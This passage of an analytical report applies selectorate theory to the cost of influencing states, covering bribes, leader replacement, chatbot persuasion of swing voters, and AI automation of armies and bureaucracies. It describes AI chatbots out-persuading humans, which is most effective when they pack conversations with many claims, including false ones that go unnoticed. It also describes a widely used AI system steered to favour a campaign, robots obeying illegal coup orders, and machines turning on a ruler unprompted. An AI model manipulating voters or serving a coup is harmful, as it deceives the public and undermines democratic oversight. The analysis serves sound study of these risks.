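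Harari's autocrat does not know that he is conceding anything. The AI pays him nothing and could shape every decision he consults it about. An influencer that buys policy needs money, while one that deceives the ruler needs access and his trust, which it could quickly lose if he discovered the deception.

The two arguments also rely on different features of a small-coalition state. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's leader is cheap to buy because she has few people to compensate, while Harari's autocrat is vulnerable because nobody around him can block his decisions. In the United States, the people who can block a president's decisions are mostly a few hundred legislators, judges and governors, far fewer than the members of the president's winning coalition.

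States with small coalitions usually lack independent legislatures and courts, so the two arguments mostly apply to the same countries. They lead to different conclusions about a junta in which ten generals have to approve every major decision. An influencer could buy a policy there cheaply by paying the leader enough to satisfy the other nine, but deceiving the leader alone would achieve little. The arguments also lead to different conclusions about an elected president who can order a military strike without asking anyone. Paying him to order one against his voters' wishes would be expensive, but a trusted adviser with false intelligence might need to convince only him.

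## The case that the number of supporters is a poor guide to the cost of winning a state

An influencer's total cost is the number of people it has to win multiplied by the average cost of winning one. Selectorate theory supplies only the first number. The cost per person can vary by a factor of thousands, since a general who commands the palace guard may want a fortune, while a voter may change her mind after a fifteen-minute conversation. A small coalition can therefore be very expensive to win. A large electorate can also be cheaper to win than its size suggests, because a hundred thousand voters can decide an election in a democracy with tens of millions.

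### Buying a policy and replacing a leader

A leader with thirty supporters can sell a policy concession cheaply, but she may refuse. The influencer might then try to replace her by financing a challenger. In the example country of 10,000 residents, the equations that gave the price of a concession also give the price of replacing her this way.

If the leader learns of the outside money in time and spends her entire reserve, for one round, on keeping her supporters, the challenger can match that offer because he bids with the same public budget. But her supporters still expect to lose most of their future private goods if he wins, and the influencer's money has to make up for that loss in a single round. The loss to each supporter is 18.6 units of satisfaction when there are thirty supporters, more than half of what each gets in a normal round, but only 0.4 units when there are 5,000.

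The table compares the resulting cost of replacing the leader to the price she would charge for adopting a policy that lowers every resident's satisfaction by one unit per round.

| Supporters needed (W) | Buying the policy | Replacing the leader | Replacement cost as a share of her normal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 560 | 46,300 | 55% |
| 300 | 2,000 | 32,500 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 5,200 | 2,200 | 1.5% |

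As W grows, buying a policy gets more expensive and replacing the leader gets cheaper. Removing the leader with thirty supporters costs about eighty times as much as buying the policy from her, because she pays her supporters well, they would almost certainly lose that pay under a successor, and she has a large reserve for a crisis. Removing the leader with 5,000 supporters costs less than half as much as buying the policy, because her supporters have little to lose from a change of leader.

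If one defection is enough to bring the leader down, the influencer could save money by bribing a single supporter. If the influencer keeps his identity secret, the leader has to spread her reserve over all her supporters. The bribe would then be about 1,590 in a coalition of 30, 133 in a coalition of 300 and 0.6 in a coalition of 5,000. In the coalition of 30, that is more than four times what the leader normally pays him in private goods. If she found out who he was, she could offer him her whole reserve of 28,026 or replace him.

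These replacement costs apply only if the leader is warned. If she did not expect the money, a small sum would bring her down, whatever the size of her coalition.

A new leader may also be worth less to the influencer than a policy. The challenger cannot commit to adopting what the influencer wants, just as he cannot promise a defector a permanent place in his coalition. In the model he behaves like the old leader once he is in office, so the influencer might have to pay again to get the policy from him. Paying for a new leader makes sense mainly if that leader already wants the policy, or if the influencer can still hurt him after he takes over.

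Real prices are hard to come by, although Peru's intelligence chief recorded many of the bribes he paid in the late 1990s.

### Purges and secret supporters

The high cost of replacing an autocrat depends on her supporters feeling safe with her. Stalin's and Idi Amin's colleagues did not. Zeilberger calculates what a leader must spend when her supporters are as unsure of their future under her as under a rival, so that she has to match the rival's full offer. With 300 supporters, she must provide 602 units of public goods instead of 352 and 52 units of private goods instead of 43, and her reserve falls from 20,780 to zero.

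This lowers an influencer's cost of replacing the leader from 32,500 to almost zero, because she has no money left to outbid anyone. But it raises her price for the one-unit policy from 2,000 to about 4,300, because she already spends so much on her supporters that making them a little happier costs more than before. With thirty supporters the price rises from 560 to about 2,000, and with 5,000 supporters it hardly changes. Zeilberger likewise finds that uncertainty matters less as the coalition grows.

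An influencer might therefore weaken a dictator without paying anyone, by making his supporters believe that a purge is coming. Their confidence can collapse quickly. Zeilberger cites Hosni Mubarak, who had ruled Egypt for three decades when his supporters lost confidence in their future with him in less than a month. The army then removed him in February 2011.

The evidence for the theory is mixed, however. It predicts that rulers who purge often will provide generous private and public goods. Zeilberger finds plenty of corruption in such regimes, which fits the prediction about private goods, but acknowledges that Stalin and Amin are hard to reconcile with the prediction about public goods. One explanation she offers is that these rulers had weakened every potential challenger. In that case, their frightened supporters had nobody to defect to, and an influencer would first have had to find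 or create a rival.

Purges also make it dangerous to accept a bribe. In Zeilberger's model, a supporter who loses his place loses only his private goods, but Melnick and colleagues allow for harsher penalties, including prison and death. A supporter who expects to be shot if the leader catches him will want a bribe worth far more than his lost salary, and he can prove his loyalty by reporting the offer.

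In their model, a purge is most likely when a leader is new. Suppose half of her first coalition is unreliable and she identifies a fifth of the remaining unreliable members each year. She then purges 10 percent of her supporters in the first year but only about 2 percent in the eleventh. Those who remain become more loyal even as she pays them less, so low pay is a poor sign that a supporter can be bought. An influencer would probably do best to approach supporters in the leader's first years, when they still fear being purged.

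An influencer also has to know whom to approach. Outside estimates of the number of essential supporters in North Korea range from seven to a couple of hundred. If ten real supporters are hidden among 200 plausible officials, an influencer that approaches officials at random will need about 18 attempts on average to find one supporter and 110 to find six. If each official has a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach, the influencer has a 40 percent chance of getting through 18 attempts undetected, and less than half a percent of getting through 110. A good intelligence service would do better than random guessing, but secrecy still makes a small coalition harder to win than its size suggests. Secrecy gives no protection against an influencer that goes straight to the leader, whose identity is public.

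### Elections that turn on a few votes

The number of voters who decide an election can be far smaller than the winning coalition. An American presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to whoever wins there. A candidate who won just enough states by one vote each, and got no votes elsewhere, could take office with a small minority of the national vote.

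WGBH's *how to win the presidency with 23 percent of the popular vote* (2016) estimated the smallest share of the vote that could win by adding up the states with the fewest electoral votes first. In *Winning an Election, Not a Popularity Contest*, Leinwand, Ge and colleagues (2020) used a computer to find the combination of states that required the fewest votes, which lowered the minimum to 21.3 percent of the votes cast in 2016, or about 29 million. Their combination includes even California and Texas. They suggest that fewer people vote there because the result seems certain, so each electoral vote takes fewer ballots to win. When the calculation counts everyone eligible to vote instead of those who did, the minimum is 22.2 percent.

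The figure of 29 million votes is a lower limit on the size of the winning coalition, since no real candidate will win votes in exactly the right places and none anywhere else. Even this lower limit is enormous, but an influencer would care more about how many voters have to change sides in an actual election.

In the official 2024 results, Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris by about 29,000 votes in Wisconsin, 80,000 in Michigan and 120,000 in Pennsylvania. Winning all three would have given Harris exactly 270 electoral votes, the minimum needed to win. It would have been enough for about 115,000 people in those states to switch from Trump to Harris, less than one in a thousand of the roughly 155 million people who voted nationwide.

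Britain's electoral system can also turn a minority of votes into a secure government. In the 2024 general election, Labour won 411 of the 650 seats, or 63 percent, with 33.7 percent of the vote. Only about 60 percent of registered voters took part, so roughly one in five registered voters had voted for Labour. After the election, an influencer who wanted to defeat the government in a parliamentary vote would have had to persuade about ninety Labour members to change sides.

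But an influencer learns the margins only after the count. To allow for a three-point polling error in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, it would have needed to change about 240,000 more votes, roughly tripling the total to 350,000. It might also have directed some of its effort at states that turned out not to matter. Even so, 350,000 people are a tiny fraction of the tens of millions in a president's winning coalition.

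### The price of a vote

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it costs to change a voter's mind with a chatbot. In the first experiment, a chatbot or a three-minute video argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

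The researchers then tried to get people to talk to the chatbot outside the experiment. They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including five cents for running the AI. If one conversation in twenty changes a voter's mind for at least a month, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered that cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers, lowered it to $48.

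At these prices, 115,000 votes would cost between $5.5 million and $8.5 million. The alleged bribes for a majority on FIFA's executive committee came to about $9.6 million for twelve people. If both figures are roughly right, winning a dozen officials can cost as much as winning a hundred thousand voters. But the estimate for voters is probably too low, because it is based on the cost of changing someone's view on college fees, not their vote for president.

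It is less clear that chatbots are cheaper than ordinary campaigning. Chen and colleagues estimate that online video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, but this assumes that an advertisement has only 1 percent of its experimental effect in real life. That was the lowest figure any of their twelve experts gave. The median was 14 percent, which would lower the cost to about $7. Chen and colleagues assume that the chatbot keeps its full experimental effect, and they acknowledge that these assumptions may favour the chatbot.

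Their chatbots also attracted few users. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement, only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have produced 57,000 votes if it had reached half of all American adults. Only about 5,000 of those would have been in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, where Harris needed 115,000.

### What AI adds

Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, which persuaded people about as well as campaign videos did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which newer models had an effect about 50 percent larger than the videos did. If the extra effect lasted as well as the original one, the cost of $48 to $74 would fall to $32 to $49.

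Campaigns also use human persuaders, and earlier research did not show whether AI was more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found inconsistent results across a small number of studies. It concluded that language models could match human persuaders, depending on the model, the topic and the form of the conversation.

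Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then ran a much larger comparison, with almost 19,000 conversations, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

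The AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though the most successful humans could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
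| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, about fifty words every minute and a half instead of almost 300 words in under a second.

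Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. The total number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Its advantage might therefore be smaller in speech, or with voters who will read only a sentence or two.

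The AI was also better at getting people to donate. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

AI makes the persuader's time almost free. The canvassers in these experiments earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation took about £33 of their time, while running Chen and colleagues' chatbot cost about five cents per conversation. Getting the voter's time is still expensive, since advertising accounted for $3.63 of the $3.68 that each chatbot conversation cost. Running the AI for nothing would therefore hardly lower the cost of winning a vote, but a more persuasive AI or a cheaper way of reaching voters could lower it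 a great deal.

AI does not necessarily make generals easier to win over. The participants had little at stake, whereas a dictator's supporter may agree with everything the AI writes and still stay loyal to keep his income or his life. AI persuasion probably helps more with influencing a democracy than with replacing an autocrat, which narrows the gap in difficulty that a head count suggests.

### Keeping the public divided

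If persuasion is cheap, an influencer may also need to win over fewer people. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. In the model, large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones, and the group does not know which policy it will want next year.

Suppose 80 percent of the public supports a policy that the ruling group also favours. If the group changed its mind next year, it would have to persuade 30 percent of the public at once, which would be very expensive. If the public were split evenly, the group could get whichever policy it wanted by persuading very few people. It may therefore benefit from weakening support for its own policy now. In the model, a single ruling group never moves opinion away from an even split, and the cheaper persuasion is, the faster it moves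 opinion towards one.

An outside influencer would benefit from the same division. It would need to persuade very few people to change the outcome, even though the winning coalition would still contain half the electorate.

The result can change when two groups with opposite aims take turns in power. A rival can easily win a majority from an evenly divided public, so each group may prefer to build a majority too large for the other to reverse at a reasonable price. Suppose the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift in support, and a majority of 66 percent is just large enough to be safe. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the safe majority rises to 82 percent. If it becomes ten times cheaper, even unanimous support is not safe. Kunievsky finds that when persuasion is cheap enough, the two rivals also end up dividing the public, because neither can make its gains last.

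Kunievsky does not test the model against data, and it leaves out much of ordinary politics. In the model, only the group in power can persuade anyone, so there is no opposition campaign. The public does not become more sceptical after repeated attempts to change its mind, and changing a person's mind costs the same however strongly they hold their view. The model shows why cheap persuasion might make a democracy easier to redirect, but Kunievsky does not estimate how likely that is.

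### Slow, public and contested

People who think small coalitions are easier to win can reply that a low price per voter is misleading, because an influencer that persuades voters has to wait for an election and then rely on the winner to keep her promises. A dictator can adopt a policy the same day she is paid for it.

Persuasion may also wear off while the influencer waits. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. An influencer would have to repeat its conversations or save them for the last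 weeks before an election, when others are campaigning too. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations have a more lasting effect.

A campaign of this size would also be hard to hide. At Chen and colleagues' rate of one lasting change of mind per twenty conversations, an influencer would need 2.3 million conversations to change 115,000 votes. That is about one for every seven people who voted in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania. If one person in 10,000 sent a transcript to a journalist, journalists would receive 230 transcripts. Publicity would give platforms a chance to block the accounts and opponents a chance to answer, though knowing that the persuader is an AI may not protect voters. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that posed as a human.

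Opponents could also use AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each participant heard from one persuader at a time, and nobody argued the other side. If both candidates' chatbots talked to the same voter, much of the effect might cancel out. By contrast, a general offered a bribe would rarely hear a public argument for refusing it.

This reply is much weaker if the influencer is an AI system that people already use, or the company that controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Such a system needs no advertisements to find an audience, and its conversations are private. Rival campaigns might rely on the same system, and whoever controlled it could favour one of them by deciding which positions it argued for. Voters would probably not notice if it misled them, because in the experiments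 the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Researchers and journalists could look for bias by asking the system the same questions as voters, but this would be harder if it answered them differently.

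## The case that AI lets a ruler do without supporters

An influencer bribes a general because the ruler needs him. If machines did the general's work and obeyed the ruler, she could dismiss him, and the bribe would buy nothing. Several writers on AI think automation could shrink the winning coalition (W) this way, perhaps to zero.

### The work that supporters do

Rulers rely on other people to fight, police, administer, report what is going on, and produce taxable income. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites *The Logic of Political Survival* for the point that even a dictator needs a coalition to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that its members can abandon him. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a dictator would no longer depend on a coalition if AI that follows his commands could perform the state's key functions.

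Most of the people who do this work are not in W. A conscript cannot bring the ruler down by deserting, but a general might, because thousands of conscripts obey him. Automation therefore lowers W only when it removes someone whose defection could bring the ruler down. If software replaces ten thousand tax clerks, W may not change. If drones that the ruler controls directly replace the palace guard, the guard's commander drops out of W even if he keeps his title.

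Soldiers and police are the most important case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways they restrain a government. If it mistreated them or the part of the population they come from too badly, they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. An automated force that obeyed the ruler would impose neither restraint.

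Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a democracy might end up with a robot force that carries out a head of state's illegal orders. During a crisis with a rival power, the military hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority when they conflict, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders. The scenario assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and can control robots as capable as human soldiers.

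Administrators can resist a ruler by delaying a policy, leaking it or interpreting it to suit themselves, and a minister whose department is loyal to him is dangerous to dismiss. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials would not build up power bases, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience, if the government managed to control them. A ruler with such officials could dismiss the minister and keep the department running.

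The ruler may also depend on a security chief because he knows who is plotting and could withhold that information from her. AI surveillance could reduce that dependence by identifying dissenters from phone records, cameras and messages, although she would then depend on what the system reported.

Workers and taxpayers matter mainly because they give rulers a reason to enlarge W or to look after people outside it. *Tearing at the Seams* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why elites gave other people the vote. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars, when governments needed recruits and higher taxes and offered political rights in return. Industrial employers also came to need educated workers. Drones and automated factories would weaken both motives. Von Knebel finds less support for the idea that elites mainly feared an armed public, since gun ownership and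 democracy are only weakly correlated across countries.

A democracy's electoral rules hold partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to serve a president who ignored the result of an election. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that aspiring tyrants in high office fail today because they need workers and soldiers, who believe in democracy. If AI replaced both, candidates would still need as many votes as before, so the legal W could remain in the tens of millions, but a president could govern with far fewer supporters.

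Davidson and his co-authors expect that a ruler who came to power with the help of human allies could later replace even the closest of them with AI.

### From 300 supporters to thirty

Suppose the leader in the example country of 10,000 residents automates enough of her army and ministries to cut W from 300 to 30. Public goods fall by about a third, each remaining supporter gets eight times as much in private goods, and she keeps roughly 7,200 more each round. She benefits only if the machines cost less than that per round.

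She may become safer from revolt as well, because a coalition of thirty is below the range in which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that residents pose a serious threat. (If she already feared a revolt when she had 300, she would have cut public goods to about 233 units to make it harder to organise, and automation would then take little more from residents.)

The ruler's supporters are an obstacle to cutting their number from 300 to 30. A supporter's satisfaction would rise from 25.3 units a round to 33.8 if he kept his place, but fall to 15.1 if he lost it. If the 270 who lost their places were chosen at random, the average would be about 17 units. A supporter would need to be at least 55 percent sure of staying before he favoured the change.

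Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that a leader who purges her coalition has to do it by surprise. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979. Six days later he gathered the leading figures in the government, announced that he had discovered a plot, and named 68 conspirators one at a time. Armed guards removed those who would not leave, and the men still in the room cheered. The regime later executed 22 of the 68.

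An army would be much harder to automate overnight. The ruler has to buy the machines, test them and train people to maintain them, and the officers whom the machines will replace can see it happening. Supporters who expect to lose their posts to machines under any ruler have no future income to protect, so the current ruler would lose the loyalty bonus and her reserve, as a ruler who purges at random does.

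A ruler therefore has good reason to hide what the machines are for, and she can use competition with other states as a respectable excuse for buying them. She could also reassure the thirty people she means to keep, but she would have just as much reason to reassure the 270 she plans to drop.

### Income that needs few workers

In the example country, the first 189 units of public goods pay for themselves, whatever the size of W, because they make workers more productive. A ruler who did not rely on workers' taxes would lose this reason to provide them.

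Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested how "free resources", mainly oil revenue and foreign aid, affect "core public goods", which help people organise against a government. Their index of these goods combines civil liberties, the number of radios, general strikes (as a sign of free assembly) and whether the government reports its tax revenue. They counted a leader as threatened if demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more frequent over five years.

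Among threatened leaders with the smallest coalitions, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall in core public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. The extra money had no significant effect in states with large coalitions. The data cover 108 countries between 1972 and 1994.

The role of threats is less certain. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predicted that free resources would make no difference when unrest was declining, and they found no significant effect for oil and aid combined. But oil alone was still associated with fewer core public goods, and the estimate was slightly larger than when threats were rising. Oil may therefore free rulers to restrict liberties whether or not unrest is rising.

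Income from AI could act the same way. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI produces most of a country's output, taxes on that output will replace taxes on wages, and the state will have less reason to educate its residents or listen to them. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison with oil states and urge governments to prepare taxes on AI use before they lose the incentive.

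The example country shows how much could depend on W. Suppose AI income replaces all the government's other revenue and amounts to 38,800 a round, which is what the leader has left today if she provides only the 189 units of public goods that pay for themselves. Her own share and each supporter's private goods then stay the same, and only public goods change. The last column shows what happens if AI brings in ten times as much.

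| Supporters needed (W) | Public goods with labour taxes | With AI income instead | With ten times that AI income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 229 | 2 | 20 |
| 300 | 352 | 25 | 251 |
| 5,000 | 717 | 170 | 1,699 |

If AI income only replaces labour taxes, residents lose whatever the size of the coalition, because leaders no longer gain revenue by keeping workers healthy. If AI income is ten times the labour taxes it replaces, residents of the state with 5,000 supporters get more than twice the public goods they have now. Residents of the state with thirty supporters get less than a tenth of what they have now, even though their government is far richer.

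The two units in the first row are almost certainly too few for a real state. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent heavily on health care, subsidies and public jobs for their citizens. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of these two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Von Knebel expects that rulers with AI income might likewise provide basic services to keep the public quiet, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all. Health care threatens a ruler less than a free press does, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that health measures depend much less on free resources than their core public goods do.

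The comparison with oil has other weaknesses. A software company, unlike an oilfield, can escape tax by transferring its intellectual property to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Irwin and colleagues add that many countries would have to rent computing power from the few that own it. In the countries that rent, automation might eliminate wage tax revenue without replacing it. If the tax that workers pay at each level of public goods fell by half, the leader with thirty supporters would keep only about 7,500 a round instead of 28,000. She might then automate her army while trying to protect ordinary jobs.

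AI also requires more from a country than oil does. It needs a great deal of reliable electricity, and von Knebel describes skilled people as a key bottleneck in AI development. A government that wanted AI income would have to secure both, though it could do so without educating most of its residents. Companies also need customers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and people without wages buy little unless the state gives them money.

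The comparison with oil wealth understates the danger in one respect. Even the richest oil monarch still needs soldiers who will obey him, whereas AI might provide both the money and the army.

### When no supporter can object

Cutting the winning coalition (W) from 300 people to 30 lowers the leader's price for a policy concession from 2,000c to 560c, where c is the satisfaction each resident loses per round. The same formula gives about 100c with a single supporter. With no supporters, she has nobody to compensate, and only her own opinion of the policy could stop her from agreeing to it.

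An influencer would then need to win over only the ruler, but that might be hard. In the model, a leader always wants more money, but a real ruler who controlled an automated economy might already have all she wanted. In that case, the influencer would have to find something else to offer her, or deceive her. Deception would be more dangerous than it is now, because a ruler often learns that a policy has gone wrong from supporters who want compensation. Without them, her AI systems might be her only source of information.

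An influencer that failed to win over the ruler would have few alternatives. It would have no generals to bribe into backing a challenger, and a revolt by residents would be unlikely to succeed. It would have to wait for the ruler to die or try to take over the machines.

The model becomes unreliable at this point, as the last steps of the calculation show.

| Supporters needed (W) | Private goods per supporter | Total cost of private goods | Leader keeps |
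|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 347 | 10,400 | 28,026 |
| 10 | 995 | 9,900 | 28,740 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 9,700 | 29,072 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 38,812 |

Getting rid of 29 of her 30 supporters gains the leader only about 1,000 a round, but getting rid of the last one gains her another 9,700. A challenger who needs just one defector can offer that person nearly the whole budget for a round, so the leader must pay her last supporter a great deal to stay. On these figures, a ruler gains little from automation until it replaces the last supporter she needs.

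That person might well cost more than 9,700. In the model, a supporter cannot hold out for more than the standard rate, because the leader can replace him with another member of the selectorate. A supporter who was the only engineer able to repair the leader's drones could hold out for more.

The model is not useful for studying a leader with no supporters. In the model, a leader can fall only if a supporter defects, so a leader without supporters rules forever. This follows from how the game defines a change of leader and is not evidence that a real ruler would be safe, because a rival could still hack her drones or build his own.

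In the model, a challenger needs a coalition as large as the leader's, but AI could let the leader manage with a smaller one. Suppose she needed only 30 supporters while a challenger without AI still needed 300. He would have to divide his offer among ten times as many people, so she could keep each of her supporters loyal with 75 units of private goods instead of 347. She would keep about 36,500 a round, much more than if automation had helped them both equally. Her price for a concession would also fall, from 560c to about 260c.

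If a challenger had better machines than the leader and needed fewer than 78 supporters, a leader who still needed 300 could not afford to keep them, even if she spent her entire budget. Davidson and his co-authors point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. They worry that the head of an AI company or a senior official might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Automation could therefore remove a ruler as easily as entrench her, depending on who gets it first.

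These calculations go beyond what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith published, and they treat machines simply as a way to need fewer people. In an automated state, it might make more sense to define W as the people who must approve before the machines act. The Astral Codex Ten post considers several arrangements for the United States. If military AI obeyed the president alone, she could stage a coup at any time. If it also required the consent of the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they could join her in an oligarchy. If 51 percent of voters had to approve every order with personal digital keys, W would again be enormous, but the post expresses doubt that any country would adopt such a system.

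He prefers AI soldiers that are themselves committed to democracy and would refuse to help anyone overthrow it. An influencer who wanted to overthrow it would then gain little by winning over the president, and would do better to change the soldiers' values.

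## The case that AI gives rulers new people, or machines, to depend on

A ruler who replaces her generals with machines still needs technicians to build, repair and retrain the machines. If she cannot judge the technicians' work, they could turn the machines against her without her noticing, and an influencer could try to win them over instead of her generals. The machines could also act against her without anyone directing them to. In either case, she would depend on the technicians or the machines instead of the generals, and an influencer might have fewer people to win than before.

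### Engineers the ruler cannot check

Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier (2026), a political scientist and a security expert, make this argument in *The AI Autocrat*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They begin with an old problem. Dictators need capable subordinates but have reason to fear them, because the general who wins wars is also the one best placed to stage a coup. Many therefore promote loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. (The selectorate model leaves this problem out, since all its supporters are equally able.)

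A dictator can use AI to escape the problem by monitoring subordinates more closely or by replacing them. Russian state media have tried replacing them. In March 2022 an editor, Marina Ovsyannikova, ran onto the set of a live news broadcast with a sign against the war in Ukraine. AI-generated anchors will not stage such a protest, and in 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who runs the RT network, said that a growing number of its anchors were AI-generated.

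But engineers have to maintain the systems that generate the anchors or watch the officials. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and in 193 sold the throne to the highest bidder. The engineers decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them, and the ruler knows too little about the work to notice a change. Gunitsky gives the example of Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023, when Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds, and engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay its alerts by a few hours.

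Their main evidence that rulers already feel this dependence comes from Russia. IT specialists began leaving the country after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Kremlin tried to keep them with privileges instead of threats. It deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When it mobilised reservists seven months later, it gave IT workers waivers. An AI system may need only a few engineers, but the government cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep the whole pool.

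The privileges show that the Russian government feared a shortage of engineers. They are weaker evidence that engineers influenced who ruled Russia, since governments often give tax breaks to industries they consider important. An engineer belongs to the winning coalition (W) only if he could bring the ruler down by leaving or by tampering with a system, and most of the people who got cheap mortgages could not do that.

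Engineers who are hard to replace would be expensive to keep. In the example country, the leader with thirty supporters can retain each of them for 347 units of private goods because a defector has only a 0.3 percent chance of a permanent place under a new leader. Suppose that only twenty people can maintain her machines and that any ruler needs ten of them. Each engineer then has an even chance of a place under her successor, so if nothing else changes, she has to pay each one about 615 units. An engineer whom every ruler needed would be certain of a place and would cost about 1,380 units, four times as much as an ordinary supporter.

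Paying an engineer well would not necessarily protect the ruler from an influencer. A general who changes sides has to move troops, which she can see, but an engineer can leave the dashboard running and alter what it shows. If one engineer can do this alone, the influencer needs to win only one person. The ruler could require a second engineer to approve every change, as many software companies do, but the influencer would then need to win two people, still far fewer than the thirty supporters she pays.

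### Renting the machines from abroad

Most autocracies cannot build the most capable AI systems themselves. Even in China, private companies build them. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) describes the Communist Party hiring corporations to watch online opinion and spot trouble early. The party can at least arrest a Chinese company's managers, but a ruler who rents AI systems from abroad lacks that power over the supplier.

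Gunitsky has extended the argument to these foreign suppliers, using the United Arab Emirates as his main example. In 2026 its prime minister announced that autonomous AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. The country's flagship AI project is a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate under American law.

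The US government has already shown that it can interrupt such a service. Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the government used its export-control powers to forbid foreign nationals to use it, as Schneier describes in an essay for the *Guardian*. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. The order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, and access stayed off until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A state that ran half its offices on those models would have lost them for over two weeks.

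The order did not target any particular ruler, and cutting off a service is a crude form of influence. An American government could threaten to cut off a ruler's service unless she changed a policy, but she would still decide whether to give in. The fewer human officials she had left, the stronger the threat would be. An influencer with this kind of control over her supplier would not need to win over any member of her coalition.

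Renting an AI system might also reduce a ruler's risk of a palace coup. Autocrats have hired foreign guards for centuries because foreigners have no local followers or relatives in rival factions. Byzantine emperors relied on the Varangian Guard, and Bahrain staffs its police mostly with Pakistanis. Gunitsky points out that the Varangians stayed loyal because nobody else protected them, whereas an American AI company answers to the most powerful state in the world.

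A ruler could avoid the foreign supplier by running a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Nobody could then switch it off from abroad, but she would need chips to run it and her own engineers to maintain it, so she would again depend on the digital praetorians.

### Surveillance still needs enforcers

Using AI to monitor subordinates makes a ruler less independent of them than replacing them does, because people still have to act on what the AI finds. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but that they still rely on coercion. The people who carry out that coercion can shirk, disobey or defect.

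How much enforcement a ruler needs depends partly on how readily her AI system flags people as threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) explains that any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the ruler sets the threshold low, the police arrest many harmless people and provoke a backlash, but if she sets it high, she misses real threats.

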